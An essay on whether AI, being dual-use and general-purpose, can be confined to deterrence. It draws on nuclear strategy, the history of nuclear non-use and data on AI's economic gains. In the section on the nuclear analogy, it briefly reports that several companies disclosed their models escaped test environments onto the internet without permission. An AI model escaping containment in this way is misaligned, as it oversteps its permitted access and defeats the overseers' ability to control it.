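# Dual-Use AI and Whether It Can Be Confined to Deterrence

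## What it means to hold a capability for deterrence only

Nuclear-armed states keep their weapons mainly to deter rivals from attacking, by convincing them that an attack would do them more harm than good. A warhead can sit in its silo for decades, and if nobody ever fires it, the state that paid for it will consider the money well spent. By contrast, a single frontier AI model, one of the most capable AI systems of its day, may write code for a bank, plan logistics for an army and find flaws in software that a spy agency wants to get into, all on the same day. Leaving the model idle would mean giving up all of these uses.

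Experts and officials regularly compare AI to nuclear weapons, as Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* observes. They are thinking mainly of a future superintelligence, an AI that would surpass humans in every intellectual field, and they hope the Cold War holds lessons for it. One lesson might be restraint. States learned to live with nuclear weapons by keeping them in reserve, so perhaps they could do the same with powerful AI. Whether they could depends on what "in reserve" means, and strategists have fairly exact terms for that.

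### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means preventing an action by making whoever might take it expect to lose more than they would gain. RAND's *Deterrence*, a review of the American think tank's Cold War research, defines it similarly and also describes it more bluntly as the generation of fear.

A state can deter an attack in two ways. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation that would make the attacker regret the attack even if it succeeded. Deterrence by denial persuades the attacker that the attack will probably fail. Many states combine the two. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military practitioners, gives the example of NATO, which had fewer ground troops than the Warsaw Pact and so relied on American nuclear weapons for both denial and punishment. Today NATO drills its ground forces to convince Russia that an invasion would fail, and backs them with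 the nuclear threat.

Deterrence depends on what the rival believes. He must know which act will be punished and believe that the other side is able and willing to punish it. He also needs a credible assurance that he will not be harmed if he complies. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling explained that a threat cannot influence a victim who expects to die whatever he does, because he has no choice to make.

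Deterrence differs from compellence, a more demanding form of coercion that uses threats to make a rival do something it would rather not do. Biddle cites Alexander Downes's finding, from five empirical studies, that compellence succeeds only about 35 percent of the time. The distinction matters for AI because a state that used its lead in AI to extract trade concessions, for example, would be compelling its rivals rather than deterring them.

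### Possession, threat and use

A state that holds a capability for deterrence only keeps it solely to prevent a specified act by a rival. Under this definition, the state may threaten to use the capability only to deter that act, and may use it only if the act occurs.

Schelling's contrast between brute force and the power to hurt shows why the line between threat and use matters. Brute force succeeds when someone uses it to take or hold something directly. The power to hurt works best in reserve, because only harm that is still to come can change anyone's mind. A kidnapper who kills the hostage, for example, has nothing left to bargain with. Most everyday work with AI resembles brute force in this one respect, because someone has to run a model for it to write code, just as someone has to drive a bulldozer for it to clear a road.

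In practice, possession, threat and use overlap. Possessing a capability can amount to an unspoken threat. It can also alarm a rival who was planning nothing. In what strategists call the security dilemma, one country arms to deter its neighbour, the neighbour takes fright and arms too, and both end up less safe. Using force can also convey a threat. Schelling recounts how American forces shelled Veracruz in 1847 and refused a truce that would have let women and children leave. He argues that when the Americans took Mexico City later that year, they did not have to say what they could do to it, because the Mexican government already knew from Veracruz. States also differ on where deterrence ends. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) cites Dima Adamsky's research on strategic culture, which finds that American and other Western strategists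 tend to think deterrence has failed once force begins, while Russia treats deterrence as a continuum that continues through conflict. A promise to hold a capability "only to deter" could therefore mean different things in Washington and Moscow.

Schelling noted that the difference between coercion and brute force lies as often in the intent as in the instrument. Inspecting an object therefore cannot settle whether its owner keeps it for deterrence only. Observers have to watch what the owner does with it. It is not hard to tell whether a warhead has been fired, but when thousands of people are running an AI model at any moment, observers need to know what they are using it for.

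### Why a defence may fail to deter

The same equipment often serves as both a deterrent and a defence, which makes the two easy to confuse. A defence works if it stops an attack, but it deters only if the attacker knows of it beforehand and expects to fail. Suppose a country runs an AI system that finds and repairs flaws in its power grid's software. The system protects the grid even if no one abroad knows about it, but it does not deter a foreign hacker who is unaware of it.

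A capability can deter an adversary only if the adversary knows about it. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with the film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life on earth if the United States attacks. The device works, but it deters nobody because the Soviets haven't told anyone about it. They could easily have corrected that mistake. Deterrence is harder with capabilities that stop working once the other side learns of them. A new tank or missile usually remains effective after it is revealed. In the 1960s, however, the United States tracked Soviet missile submarines with great success and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would find countermeasures, such as quieter boats. A spy ring revealed the secret, the Soviets did find countermeasures, and the Americans needed years to regain some of the tracking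 ability they had lost.

A government that merely claims to have a secret capability may not be believed, but proving the claim lets rivals start working to counter it. Deception sometimes solves this problem. According to Green and Long, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn in the 1980s that its stealth aircraft worked while misleading them about how. In a later journal article, *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that states are more likely to signal a secret capability if it can be duplicated and if the adversary's ability to counter it is in doubt.

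Much of what AI offers for cyber operations would make a poor deterrent, because a weapon cannot deter a rival who doesn't know about it. A government can announce that it has a model that is good at finding software flaws, and it can prove this on its own old software. That general skill may deter rivals, if somewhat vaguely. But the government cannot reveal the specific flaw it has found in a rival's air-defence network, because the rival would then fix it.

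### One model, many tasks

A model is a file of numbers, called weights. Developers start with a program that contains billions of adjustable numbers, feed it vast quantities of text, code and other data, and have computers adjust the numbers repeatedly until the program predicts such material well. More training then shapes it to follow instructions. Training and running the model both require chips and processing power, which people in the field call compute. Anyone who can access the weights can copy them like any other file, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. Because the training material covers programming, chemistry, shipping, diplomacy and much else, the same model can write a bank's code or plan an army's supplies without being rebuilt. The user only has to describe the task.

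The difficulty of shelving one AI capability while using others is fairly new. Davis (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence on the Battlefield*, distinguished narrow AI, tools that each handle one discrete problem, from general AI, which most experts then thought was a long way off. American defence and intelligence agencies were already using narrow tools for logistics, planning and transport. A state could in principle have shelved one such tool and kept using the rest, which is much harder when the jobs share a single set of weights.

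The terms "dual-use" and "general-purpose" are often confused. A dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, improves many activities across the economy and the armed forces. A large rocket is dual-use because it can carry a satellite or a warhead, but it does little for farming or accountancy. AI is both dual-use and general-purpose. Lonergan, following Michael Horowitz, calls it more like electricity than nuclear weapons because it makes other capabilities work better and is not a military capability in itself. The Stanley Center's *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) predicted that military use of AI would become about as widespread as military use of computers.

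Much of that use takes place in competition short of war, which includes trade, research, espionage, cyber operations, influence and military preparation. Plummer (2025), a former US defence official, argues in *Operating AI in the Gray Zone* that AI will matter most here, and that Congress and defence officials have spent a decade on the less urgent question of how it will change combat. Plummer thinks the trouble comes more from how easily AI can be moved from one use to another than from how powerful it is. A model that helps a missile pick out an enemy destroyer can also help someone pick out voters, dissidents or markets.

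### The argument against confinement

From these notions one can build an argument that states cannot hold AI as they hold nuclear weapons. It has five steps.

1. A capability stays in a deterrent role only if using it short of war gains its holder little, if observers can tell forbidden use from permitted use, and if they detect a switch to forbidden use in time to answer it.
2. Powerful AI is valuable short of war.
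3. Observers find its uses hard to tell apart.
4. Nobody can now reliably detect a switch from one use to another.
5. So states cannot confine AI as a whole to deterrence, though they might confine particular applications.

As it stands, step 1 is too strict. It treats gain, distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell one use from another) and detection as separate tests that a capability must pass one by one, when in fact strength in one can make up for weakness elsewhere. If a state gains nothing by breaking a rule, it will probably keep the rule with nobody watching. If it gains a great deal, it may still keep the rule provided that rivals would certainly catch it and make it pay. The definition of deterrence suggests a better version. Let *g* be what a state gains from a forbidden use, *p* the chance that others detect the use in time, and *c* the cost they can then impose. The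 state has reason to hold back when

*p* × *c* > *g*.

For illustration, if a breach brings a gain of 10 and a penalty of 50 when caught, rivals need more than a one-in-five chance of catching it to deter it. If the gain is 40, they need more than a four-in-five chance. The formula leaves out scruple, habit and the fear of accidents, all of which can hold a state back, and every quantity in it is someone's guess. According to step 2, *g* is large for AI, and according to steps 3 and 4, *p* is small. If both claims are true, confinement fails. A critic could defend confinement by showing that *g* is small enough or *p* is large enough.

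The nuclear comparison offers suggestive support for step 4. After the first Soviet atomic test, British and American weather aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive traces of the explosion, and even then some senior officials in Washington refused to believe a test had taken place until they saw more evidence. According to the Modern War Institute article, there will be no equivalent of those filters when someone first deploys a superintelligence. This supports step 4 only by analogy, because it concerns the arrival of a new capability, while step 4 concerns a change in how someone uses an existing one. A change of use may well be harder to detect, since the building, the chips and the weights can all stay the same.

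Step 5 has some support in the literature. Lonergan doubts that states can deter rivals from developing advanced AI, as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction would require. Under that proposed regime, states threaten to sabotage each other's bids for AI dominance. She thinks a general deterrent against unwanted military uses of AI may also be "a bridge too far", because the technology is everywhere and has civilian uses too. She considers it more feasible to deter specific uses in specific situations. Deterring others' AI is a different problem from reserving a state's own AI for deterrence, but both depend on whether anyone can distinguish one use of AI clearly enough to apply a rule to it.

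### The case for splitting AI up

Those who think confinement is possible can reply that the argument wrongly treats AI as a whole as the thing to be confined. Nobody could confine electricity to deterrence, but states can still keep a warhead in its silo even though it needs an electrical charge to detonate. On this view, states should likewise consider confining particular applications of AI. For instance, the owner of a tool for disabling a rival's power grid could keep it on separate computers under separate command and run it only in reply to an attack.

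Plummer's own proposal partly does this. It would have the US government sort uses of AI in peacetime rivalry into prohibited, restricted and permitted. Prohibited uses would include mass deception with deepfakes and invented personas, and interference in another country's elections. Officials could use AI to predict an adversary's wartime decisions or to enforce sanctions, but only within limits and under audit. They could use it with few limits for early warning of threats and to protect critical infrastructure. The scheme could restrain the US government without reassuring China, because it sorts uses by purpose and a rival doesn't know what the US government's purposes are.

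AI companies have withheld some models from general release and limited certain functions of others to selected users, which shows that the builder of a powerful system need not put it to every use at once. But a company that withholds a model from the public can still use it in-house. A state that held a capability for deterrence only would have to restrict its own use of it.

How far splitting can go depends on whether the dangerous ability can be separated from the useful one. It often can be for a finished weapon. This is much less clear for a skill such as finding software flaws, which defenders need to repair their own systems and attackers need to break into someone else's.

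## Why nuclear weapons are held mainly for deterrence

The United States dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and no state has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since. Nine states now own such weapons, and several have lost wars without firing one. People who hope to keep powerful AI in reserve want a similar record, but the nuclear record is less clear-cut than it looks, and its causes may not apply to AI.

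### From Brodie to McNamara

Within a year of Hiroshima, the American strategist Bernard Brodie wrote that the military had so far existed chiefly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them" (1946, quoted by Modern War Institute). Winning would be worth little to a country that lost its cities in the process. A state should therefore make sure above all that it could strike back, because an enemy who knew this would have good reason not to attack.

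It was unclear how nuclear weapons could deter smaller provocations. Once the Soviet Union could hit back, the United States could not destroy Moscow over West Berlin without inviting its own destruction. Ferguson (2026), in *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History*, credits Henry Kissinger's *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy* (1957) with recognizing that nobody would believe a threat so dangerous to carry out. Kissinger's remedy was to prepare for limited nuclear wars. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling proposed a different remedy, which he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Instead of threatening a deliberate nuclear war, a government can take a step that makes an unintended one more likely, such as sending troops into a contested city, and leave its rival to decide whether to press on.

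Robert McNamara, who ran the Pentagon from 1961 to 1968, argued in *The Military Role of Nuclear Weapons* (1983) that nuclear weapons had no military use except to deter an opponent from using them. He also disclosed that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that he believed both had agreed. Yet while he was in office, NATO adopted a strategy that allowed it to use them first if it was losing a conventional war. His view of what the weapons were good for therefore differed from what the alliance told Moscow it would do with them.

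### No first use and sole purpose

Governments that want to commit themselves to something like McNamara's view can make two kinds of declaration. In a no-first-use pledge, a state promises not to use nuclear weapons unless someone else uses them first. In a sole-purpose declaration, it states that it has the weapons only to deter nuclear attack. A government that had made only the second declaration might strike first if it believed a nuclear attack was minutes away, and still claim that it had kept to the sole purpose.

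Most nuclear-armed states, including the two with by far the largest arsenals, officially keep their weapons to deter other attacks as well as nuclear ones. China, by contrast, has promised since its first test in 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first. India makes the same promise but reserves the right to answer chemical or biological attacks with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made the pledge in 1982 and Russia dropped it in 1993. Since 2024, Russian doctrine has allowed a nuclear reply to a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty or territory. The United States has never made the pledge. As a candidate, Joe Biden favoured declaring that the sole purpose of US nuclear weapons was to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, retaliate against one, but his administration declined to do so in its 2022 nuclear review.

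Rivals cannot verify a no-first-use pledge, because the same missile can be used to strike first or to retaliate. They look instead at the size and readiness of the force, which can be interpreted in different ways. China restated its pledge in a November 2025 white paper, which also promised to keep its forces at the minimum its security required. Liang (2026) reports that, according to American intelligence, China has meanwhile put intercontinental missiles into a third of the silos at its new bases. This is consistent with the pledge, because a larger force is more likely to survive an attack and retaliate, but a state preparing to abandon the pledge would do the same.

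### Why no state has used one since 1945

Scholars have proposed at least five causes for this restraint. Some come from the physics of nuclear weapons, which AI doesn't share, but others come from strategy or custom, which people might reproduce for AI.

**Retaliation** is the most familiar explanation, and it is a strategic one. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) summarizes mutual assured destruction as the doctrine that if two states each have nuclear weapons that can survive the other's first strike, near-certain retaliation will deter both from a large-scale attack. Physics makes nuclear retaliation enormously destructive, but governments still have to build forces that survive. Retaliation explains American and Soviet restraint towards each other quite well. It explains restraint much less well in the years before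 1949, when only the United States had the bomb, and in wars against countries that had none. Britain did not use nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, and the Soviet Union left Afghanistan without using them.

Nuclear weapons are held mainly for deterrence partly because they are **poor weapons for most battles**. Their blast, fire and fallout are hard to confine to a target and can ruin whatever the attacker hoped to capture. In 1967 four scientists advising the Pentagon studied the use of small nuclear weapons in Vietnam. They found that the enemy moved in scattered groups under forest and offered few targets worth a warhead, while crowded American bases would make excellent targets if the other side ever obtained such weapons. Colin Powell, the top American officer during the 1991 Gulf War, recalled in his memoirs a staff study which found that seriously damaging a single armoured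 division spread out in the Iraqi desert would take a considerable number of nuclear weapons. Their use might look more tempting against other targets, such as a fleet at sea or a deep bunker.

The third explanation is **custom**. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), Nina Tannenwald examined American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf, where fear of direct nuclear retaliation was not enough to explain why the United States held back. She found that officials increasingly saw nuclear use as something a civilised country does not do, and that even those who disliked this attitude had to take it into account. In 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles complained that Washington would have to find some way to remove the taboo, which suggests that it was already restraining policy. But officials who call an option unthinkable often have practical reasons for rejecting it as well, and historians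 cannot easily tell how much each mattered.

The nuclear taboo has less support in public opinion. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino asked a sample of Americans to imagine a ground war with Iran that would kill 20,000 more American soldiers, and whether they would approve of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to end it. Nearly 60 percent said they would, even if the strike killed two million civilians. This suggests that voters might not punish a president who broke the taboo. It doesn't show that presidents feel no inhibition, because survey respondents don't carry a president's responsibility.

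The fourth cause, **unmistakable use**, comes almost entirely from physics. A nuclear explosion produces a distinctive flash, shakes the ground and usually leaves radioactive debris. Observers may need time to work out who was responsible, especially if someone smuggled the bomb in, but they will not mistake it for something else. Schelling saw that this greatly helps sustain a custom of non-use. In *Arms and Influence* he observed that two enemies can settle on using no gas far more easily than on using some gas, because "some" raises the questions of how much, where and against whom. "No nuclear weapons" is a similarly simple rule, and everybody would know at once if somebody had broken it.

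Finally, **only states have the bomb**. A bomb needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that neither is widely available, which gives governments a chance to control who acquires the bomb. Inspections and treaties built on that scarcity. As a result, only a few states have nuclear weapons, and all of them have territory and a population to lose. A state monopoly would not by itself stop those states from using the weapons, but it keeps the weapons away from people whom retaliation might not deter.

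In terms of the inequality *p* × *c* > *g*, the chance of detecting a nuclear explosion (*p*) is close to one, the harm that others can inflict in response (*c*) may be the attacker's own destruction, and the gain (*g*) is usually small. The custom of not using nuclear weapons also discourages their use, though the formula leaves it out. Because these causes act together, we cannot tell from history which would have been enough alone. The wars against non-nuclear countries come closest to a test. Restraint held in those wars without the threat of direct retaliation, so small gains and custom must explain much of it. Between nuclear-armed rivals, the stakes can be far higher, and it would be rash to rely on either without the threat of retaliation.

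### Pointing the gun

Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans before he leaked the Pentagon Papers, thought it far too narrow to count only explosions as "use", as this section has so far. A robber who points a gun at someone's head is using it whether or not he pulls the trigger, and Ellsberg argued that American presidents had repeatedly used nuclear weapons in this way. His examples range from the bombers Truman sent to Europe during the Berlin blockade of 1948 to Nixon's secret threats against North Vietnam.

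If he is right, nuclear weapons have never served only to deter. Many of these threats were arguably deterrent, since the bombers of 1948 were a warning to Stalin not to go further. But Nixon wanted Hanoi to accept his terms for ending a war, which is compellence. Political scientists have disagreed for more than a decade about whether such threats work.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann examined about 210 threats between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another give something up or change what it was doing. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, and other states about 32 percent. They argue that nuclear threats are a poor way to take things because the weapons are no good for seizing territory intact, and because carrying out the threat would harm the coercer so much that the target doubts it will happen.

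Matthew Kroenig, in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013), reached a more favourable conclusion from different data. He compared the two sides' arsenals in 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and found that the side with more warheads achieved its basic goals more often. In his account, the better-armed state expects to suffer somewhat less in a nuclear war, so it can run more risk than its opponent, which backs down first.

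These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies test different things. Sechser and Fuhrmann test whether having nuclear weapons helps a state extract concessions from any opponent. Kroenig tests whether having more of them helps against another nuclear power, and he counts a state that successfully defends what it already has as a winner, even though it has only deterred its rival and not coerced it into anything new. He also has few crises and counts each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, so he has less independent evidence than the number of observations suggests. Sechser and Fuhrmann's data omit countries that give way before anyone threatens them. Their study is still the more relevant one on whether nuclear weapons are useful for gain, and it gives no sign that these weapons improve the usual poor odds of compellence.

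Nuclear weapons may protect a state from coercion more reliably than they help it coerce others. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast on AI risk, Sam Winter-Levy describes the conventional view among theorists that contests between nuclear-armed states depend less on which side is stronger than on which has steadier nerves and cares more about the outcome. Pressure and even war remain possible, but there is a limit to what anyone can force a nuclear-armed state to accept.

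Russia's war in Ukraine shows both the uses and the limits of nuclear threats. Vladimir Putin warned outsiders against interfering on the day of the invasion in February 2022, and put his nuclear forces on special alert three days later. NATO governments sent no combat troops, and they argued for months over tanks and long-range missiles before supplying them. Nobody knows exactly how much of that caution the threats caused. They did not make Ukraine surrender or stop Western arms from arriving, and in 2024 Ukrainian troops crossed into Russia itself. According to *The Nuclear Threat Is Roaring Back, Thanks to Donald Trump*, a 2026 column in the Rim Country Gazette, analysts have generally regarded Putin's threats to use a small nuclear weapon as posturing, and fear of the American response has so far made him unlikely to carry them out. Russia's warnings to NATO were deterrent threats, but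 they also gave cover to an invasion, so a state that uses its nuclear weapons only for deterrence is not necessarily behaving peacefully.

### Battlefield weapons and the fighting below them

Small nuclear weapons for battlefield use would be unnecessary if nuclear weapons served only to deter nuclear attack. Yet at the peak, around 1970, the United States kept some 7,000 warheads in Europe, including artillery shells and land mines, and officers trained to fire them. NATO argued that these weapons made its threats believable, because an alliance that could use one small warhead was less likely to be bluffing than one whose only option was all-out nuclear war. The argument has some merit, but it also shows how broadly deterrence can be defined, since preparing to fight a nuclear war and preparing to deter one may require much the same equipment. Interest in such weapons continues. Kimball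 (2026), in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, writes that the United States, China and Russia are all trying to upgrade their arsenals, partly with "more usable" tactical weapons for regional wars.

Nuclear restraint may also have made other kinds of conflict more likely. Glenn Snyder described this effect in 1965, and strategists now call it the stability-instability paradox. When both sides are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can risk smaller fights without expecting them to escalate. In 1999, a year after India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons, Pakistani troops seized mountain positions on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. India fought for weeks to drive them out but kept its own forces from crossing the line.

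Paul Kapur interprets the same war in the opposite way in *India and Pakistan's Unstable Peace* (2005). He argues that if nuclear peace had been secure, India could have hit back with its larger army, and Pakistan would not have dared to act. He thinks Pakistan counted on the danger that the fighting might turn nuclear. Snyder's account seems to fit the superpowers better, given their decades of proxy wars and espionage, while Kapur's seems to fit South Asia. In both accounts, nuclear weapons pushed the rivalry into forms of conflict short of nuclear war. Much of this was ordinary competition, in which a rival looking for an advantage will want any tool that works below the nuclear threshold.

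### How far confinement held

The confinement of nuclear weapons to deterrence has held for explosions but not for threats. This fits the inequality, because an explosion brings little gain at an enormous risk, while a hint, an alert or a flight of bombers carries much less risk, and leaders evidently think it sometimes helps. The main reasons leaders have not exploded the weapons seem to be the threat of retaliation, the weapons' low battlefield value and the impossibility of hiding their use. Custom has probably strengthened all three by making leaders ashamed to use them.

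Luck is another cause, though hardly one that anyone could copy. According to a September 2026 article in *Foreign Affairs*, as reported by the Azerbaijani news site Minval, Washington and Moscow were one or two decisions from nuclear war in October 1962. A Soviet submarine came close to firing a nuclear torpedo at American ships. When an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, the fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear weapons. An inequality between losses and gains can explain restraint only if somebody weighs them, and in several of these episodes the decision nearly fell to a frightened officer far from his capital. Eighty-one years without nuclear use in war is a long time, but it is only one case and therefore weak evidence of how safe the arrangement was.

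### The nuclear analogy for AI

The people who build AI are among those who most often compare it to nuclear weapons. According to Minval's account of the same article, Elon Musk has called AI far more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has described the most powerful models as nuclear material that can be made into weapons. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, often points to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* quotes the US energy secretary making the comparison too, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Altman uses the comparison to argue for inspections, while the energy secretary uses it to argue for faster development.

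*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, covering the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. Hatz found that much of this literature does not depend on AI and nuclear weapons being alike, although critics usually object that they are too different for such lessons. Some authors borrow concepts, as when Mutual Assured AI Malfunction was modeled on mutual assured destruction. Others look for mistakes to avoid, as in the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have put dangerous nuclear work under international control. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. Still others revive bold proposals from the 1940s to show that serious people once considered them.

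This is a fair defence of studying nuclear history, but the review's selection criteria favoured works that find the analogy useful. Hatz left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case, and works that made no recommendations for AI. Someone who thought the comparison useless would probably not have written a paper that qualified. The uses Hatz defends also don't settle whether states could hold AI in reserve, because the vocabulary of deterrence can be used to describe even a technology that nobody could confine to deterrence.

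The objections raised in 2026 are more relevant to that question. The *Foreign Affairs* article argues that the analogy overstates the success of nuclear treaties and institutions, since what they are credited with often owed more to superpower pressure, the cost of weapons programmes or chance. Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian account of the article, also stresses that governments can track and count nuclear materials far better than AI models, which people can copy, transfer and adapt. Private companies build most AI and have strong commercial reasons to move quickly.

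War on the Rocks adds that armed forces go to great lengths to keep nuclear weapons in their own custody and prevent unauthorised use, while AI companies make their money by distributing their models for wide use. This may be the most damaging difference for confinement. A company that withheld its best model would lose the income that pays for the next one.

Custom would also have less to build on with AI, because a taboo needs an act for people to recoil from. Hiroshima showed everyone at once what the atomic bomb did. The *Foreign Affairs* article finds no comparable moment for AI. It says several companies have disclosed that their models got out of test environments and onto the internet without permission, but these incidents have done no large-scale damage and remain remote from most people's lives. Modern War Institute cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has found that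 technologies with broad uses take years or decades to spread. Such gradual change may never produce an act that could give rise to a taboo.

Some of the newer criticism concerns a different problem, that of AI systems acting on their own. Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, observes that Cold War game theory had human players and a technology that did nothing by itself, and asks what happens to the theory when AI models are players too. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, an international relations scholar's newsletter, doubts that deterrence theory can carry over, because deterrence requires the capacity to hurt and it isn't clear how anyone would hurt an AI. These are good reasons not to count on deterring such systems, but they don't address whether a government can use AI to deter other governments, or refrain from using it for anything else.

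Critics who reject the nuclear model tend to compare AI with technologies that spread widely. Perry World House's *The Path of Most Resistance* suggests earlier information technologies, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) suggests cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons. The Bulletin also suggests concentrating on norms of responsible behaviour instead of trying to lock down development. Norms did help to prevent the use of nuclear weapons, but they were backed by the threat of retaliation and the fact that nobody could hide a nuclear explosion, and states seldom had much to gain from using the weapons.

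## What AI is useful for short of war

States lose little by leaving nuclear weapons unused. The argument that AI can't be confined to deterrence assumes that states would gain too much from using AI in ordinary competition to hold it back for long. That is probably true of AI as a whole, though the evidence is uneven. Economists have good data on how AI affects programmers and reasonable data on how it affects companies. There is some public evidence of what AI does for armies and hackers, but hardly any of what it does for intelligence agencies.

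### Economic output

*Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 37 percent of American workers were using generative AI by August 2025, and that AI already affects GDP through the investment boom it has set off. The boom is weak evidence that AI is useful, because building a data centre adds to GDP even if its chips later sit idle. The size of the boost is also uncertain. Axios reports that economists at the US Federal Reserve have had trouble measuring it, because the national accounts have no separate line for AI and much of the equipment comes from abroad.

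Productivity is a better test. In July the Federal Reserve (2026) proposed indicators to show whether AI's effects are still concentrated in investment or have started to reach jobs and productivity. American workers have become more productive since late 2022, but *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) traces most of the improvement to a few industries. Productivity grew faster in industries that adopted more AI, yet adoption explained little of the change in the economy as a whole.

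Company surveys show a similar gap. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of 1,719 people by the consultancy McKinsey in May and June. Nearly nine in ten said their organisations regularly used AI somewhere, and 80 percent of those who used it in their jobs said it had made them more productive. But only 37 percent credited AI with any effect on operating profit, about the same share as a year earlier. Just 6 percent both credited it with at least 5 percent of profit and called its impact significant.

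Profits can understate what a country gains from AI. If every firm in an industry adopts the same tool, competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers, so the country becomes richer without any firm's profits rising. Workers can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In a 2025 trial by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with the AI tools of the time but believed the tools had sped them up.

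Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, avoided that problem by measuring what programmers produced. They followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, and compared each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tools, up to agents that work unsupervised, saved 180 percent more changes to their code, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and published only 30 percent more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps generally rose, but people did not use new apps more than before.

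Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks. Someone still has to review the code, test it and decide whether it is worth releasing. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human work that follows, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. A simplified version with equal weights shows how much this matters. If *A* is the amount of code and *H* the human work on it, finished output is

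*Y* = (½*A*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Starting from *A* = *H* = 1, doubling the code raises finished output by about 21 percent. Even unlimited code raises it by only 26 percent unless people also get through more work.

The study leaves out software that organisations write for their own use, which may account for much of the gain. Nearly a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI coding tools. An intelligence agency's new software will not appear in an app store either. The researchers also told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that they expect better AI to relieve some of the bottlenecks. For now, though, a state that held AI back would lose much less output than the figures for code suggest.

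### What ten years of abstaining could cost

Even a modest gain in growth adds up. Suppose two states start with equal output. One uses AI freely and grows by 5 percent a year, while its rival abstains and grows by 2 percent. After ten years, the ratio of their outputs is

(1.05 / 1.02)¹⁰ ≈ 1.34,

so the first state's output is about 34 percent larger than its rival's. If the rival spends 4 percent of its output on its armed forces, the first state can match it by spending 3 percent. The rival has kept its AI in reserve and now has less money for submarines, missiles and everything else it might use to deter an attack.

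Three percentage points of extra growth is far more than most evidence supports. Economists at the Canadian bank BMO report that the US Congressional Budget Office expects generative AI to add about 0.1 points a year. Researchers at Anthropic put the possible gain in labour productivity at 1.8 points in November 2025 and cut it to between 1.0 and 1.2 early in 2026. BMO points out that Anthropic sells AI and has an interest in high estimates. The table applies each figure to the same two states, with the abstainer still growing by 2 percent a year. The estimates measure slightly different kinds of productivity, so the comparison is rough.

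| Estimate | Extra growth per year | Lead in output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional Budget Office | 0.1 points | 1% |
| Anthropic, early 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 points | 10 to 12% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 points | 19% |
| Hypothetical example | 3 points | 34% |

A rival might worry about a 10 percent lead but would hardly worry about a 1 percent lead. No government knows in advance how large a lead AI will give, and one that fears it will be large will not want to hold back while its rival goes ahead.

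The example also assumes that a state would give up AI altogether. More plausibly, it would hold back only the best models and let businesses use the previous year's. The loss would then be whatever the newest models can do that slightly older ones can't, which is probably much smaller. But businesses would face that loss every year, starting with the companies that build the models.

### Research and intelligence

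AI might also speed up science, which could matter more in the long run than office productivity. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with security officials, reports opposing views. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to fit 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI might slow science down by letting researchers get good predictions from wrong theories. Pruet and colleagues found very few measurements that could settle the matter. Writing in February, they also conceded that AI's output had not yet qualitatively changed the foundations of national power.

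Research would be awkward to hold in reserve because nobody can say beforehand what a discovery will be good for. Materials scientists are using AI to look for superconductors that work at higher temperatures. Such materials could have many civilian uses and might also help a navy detect submarines. A state that wanted to avoid the military use would have to stop looking for the materials or find some way to restrict them afterwards.

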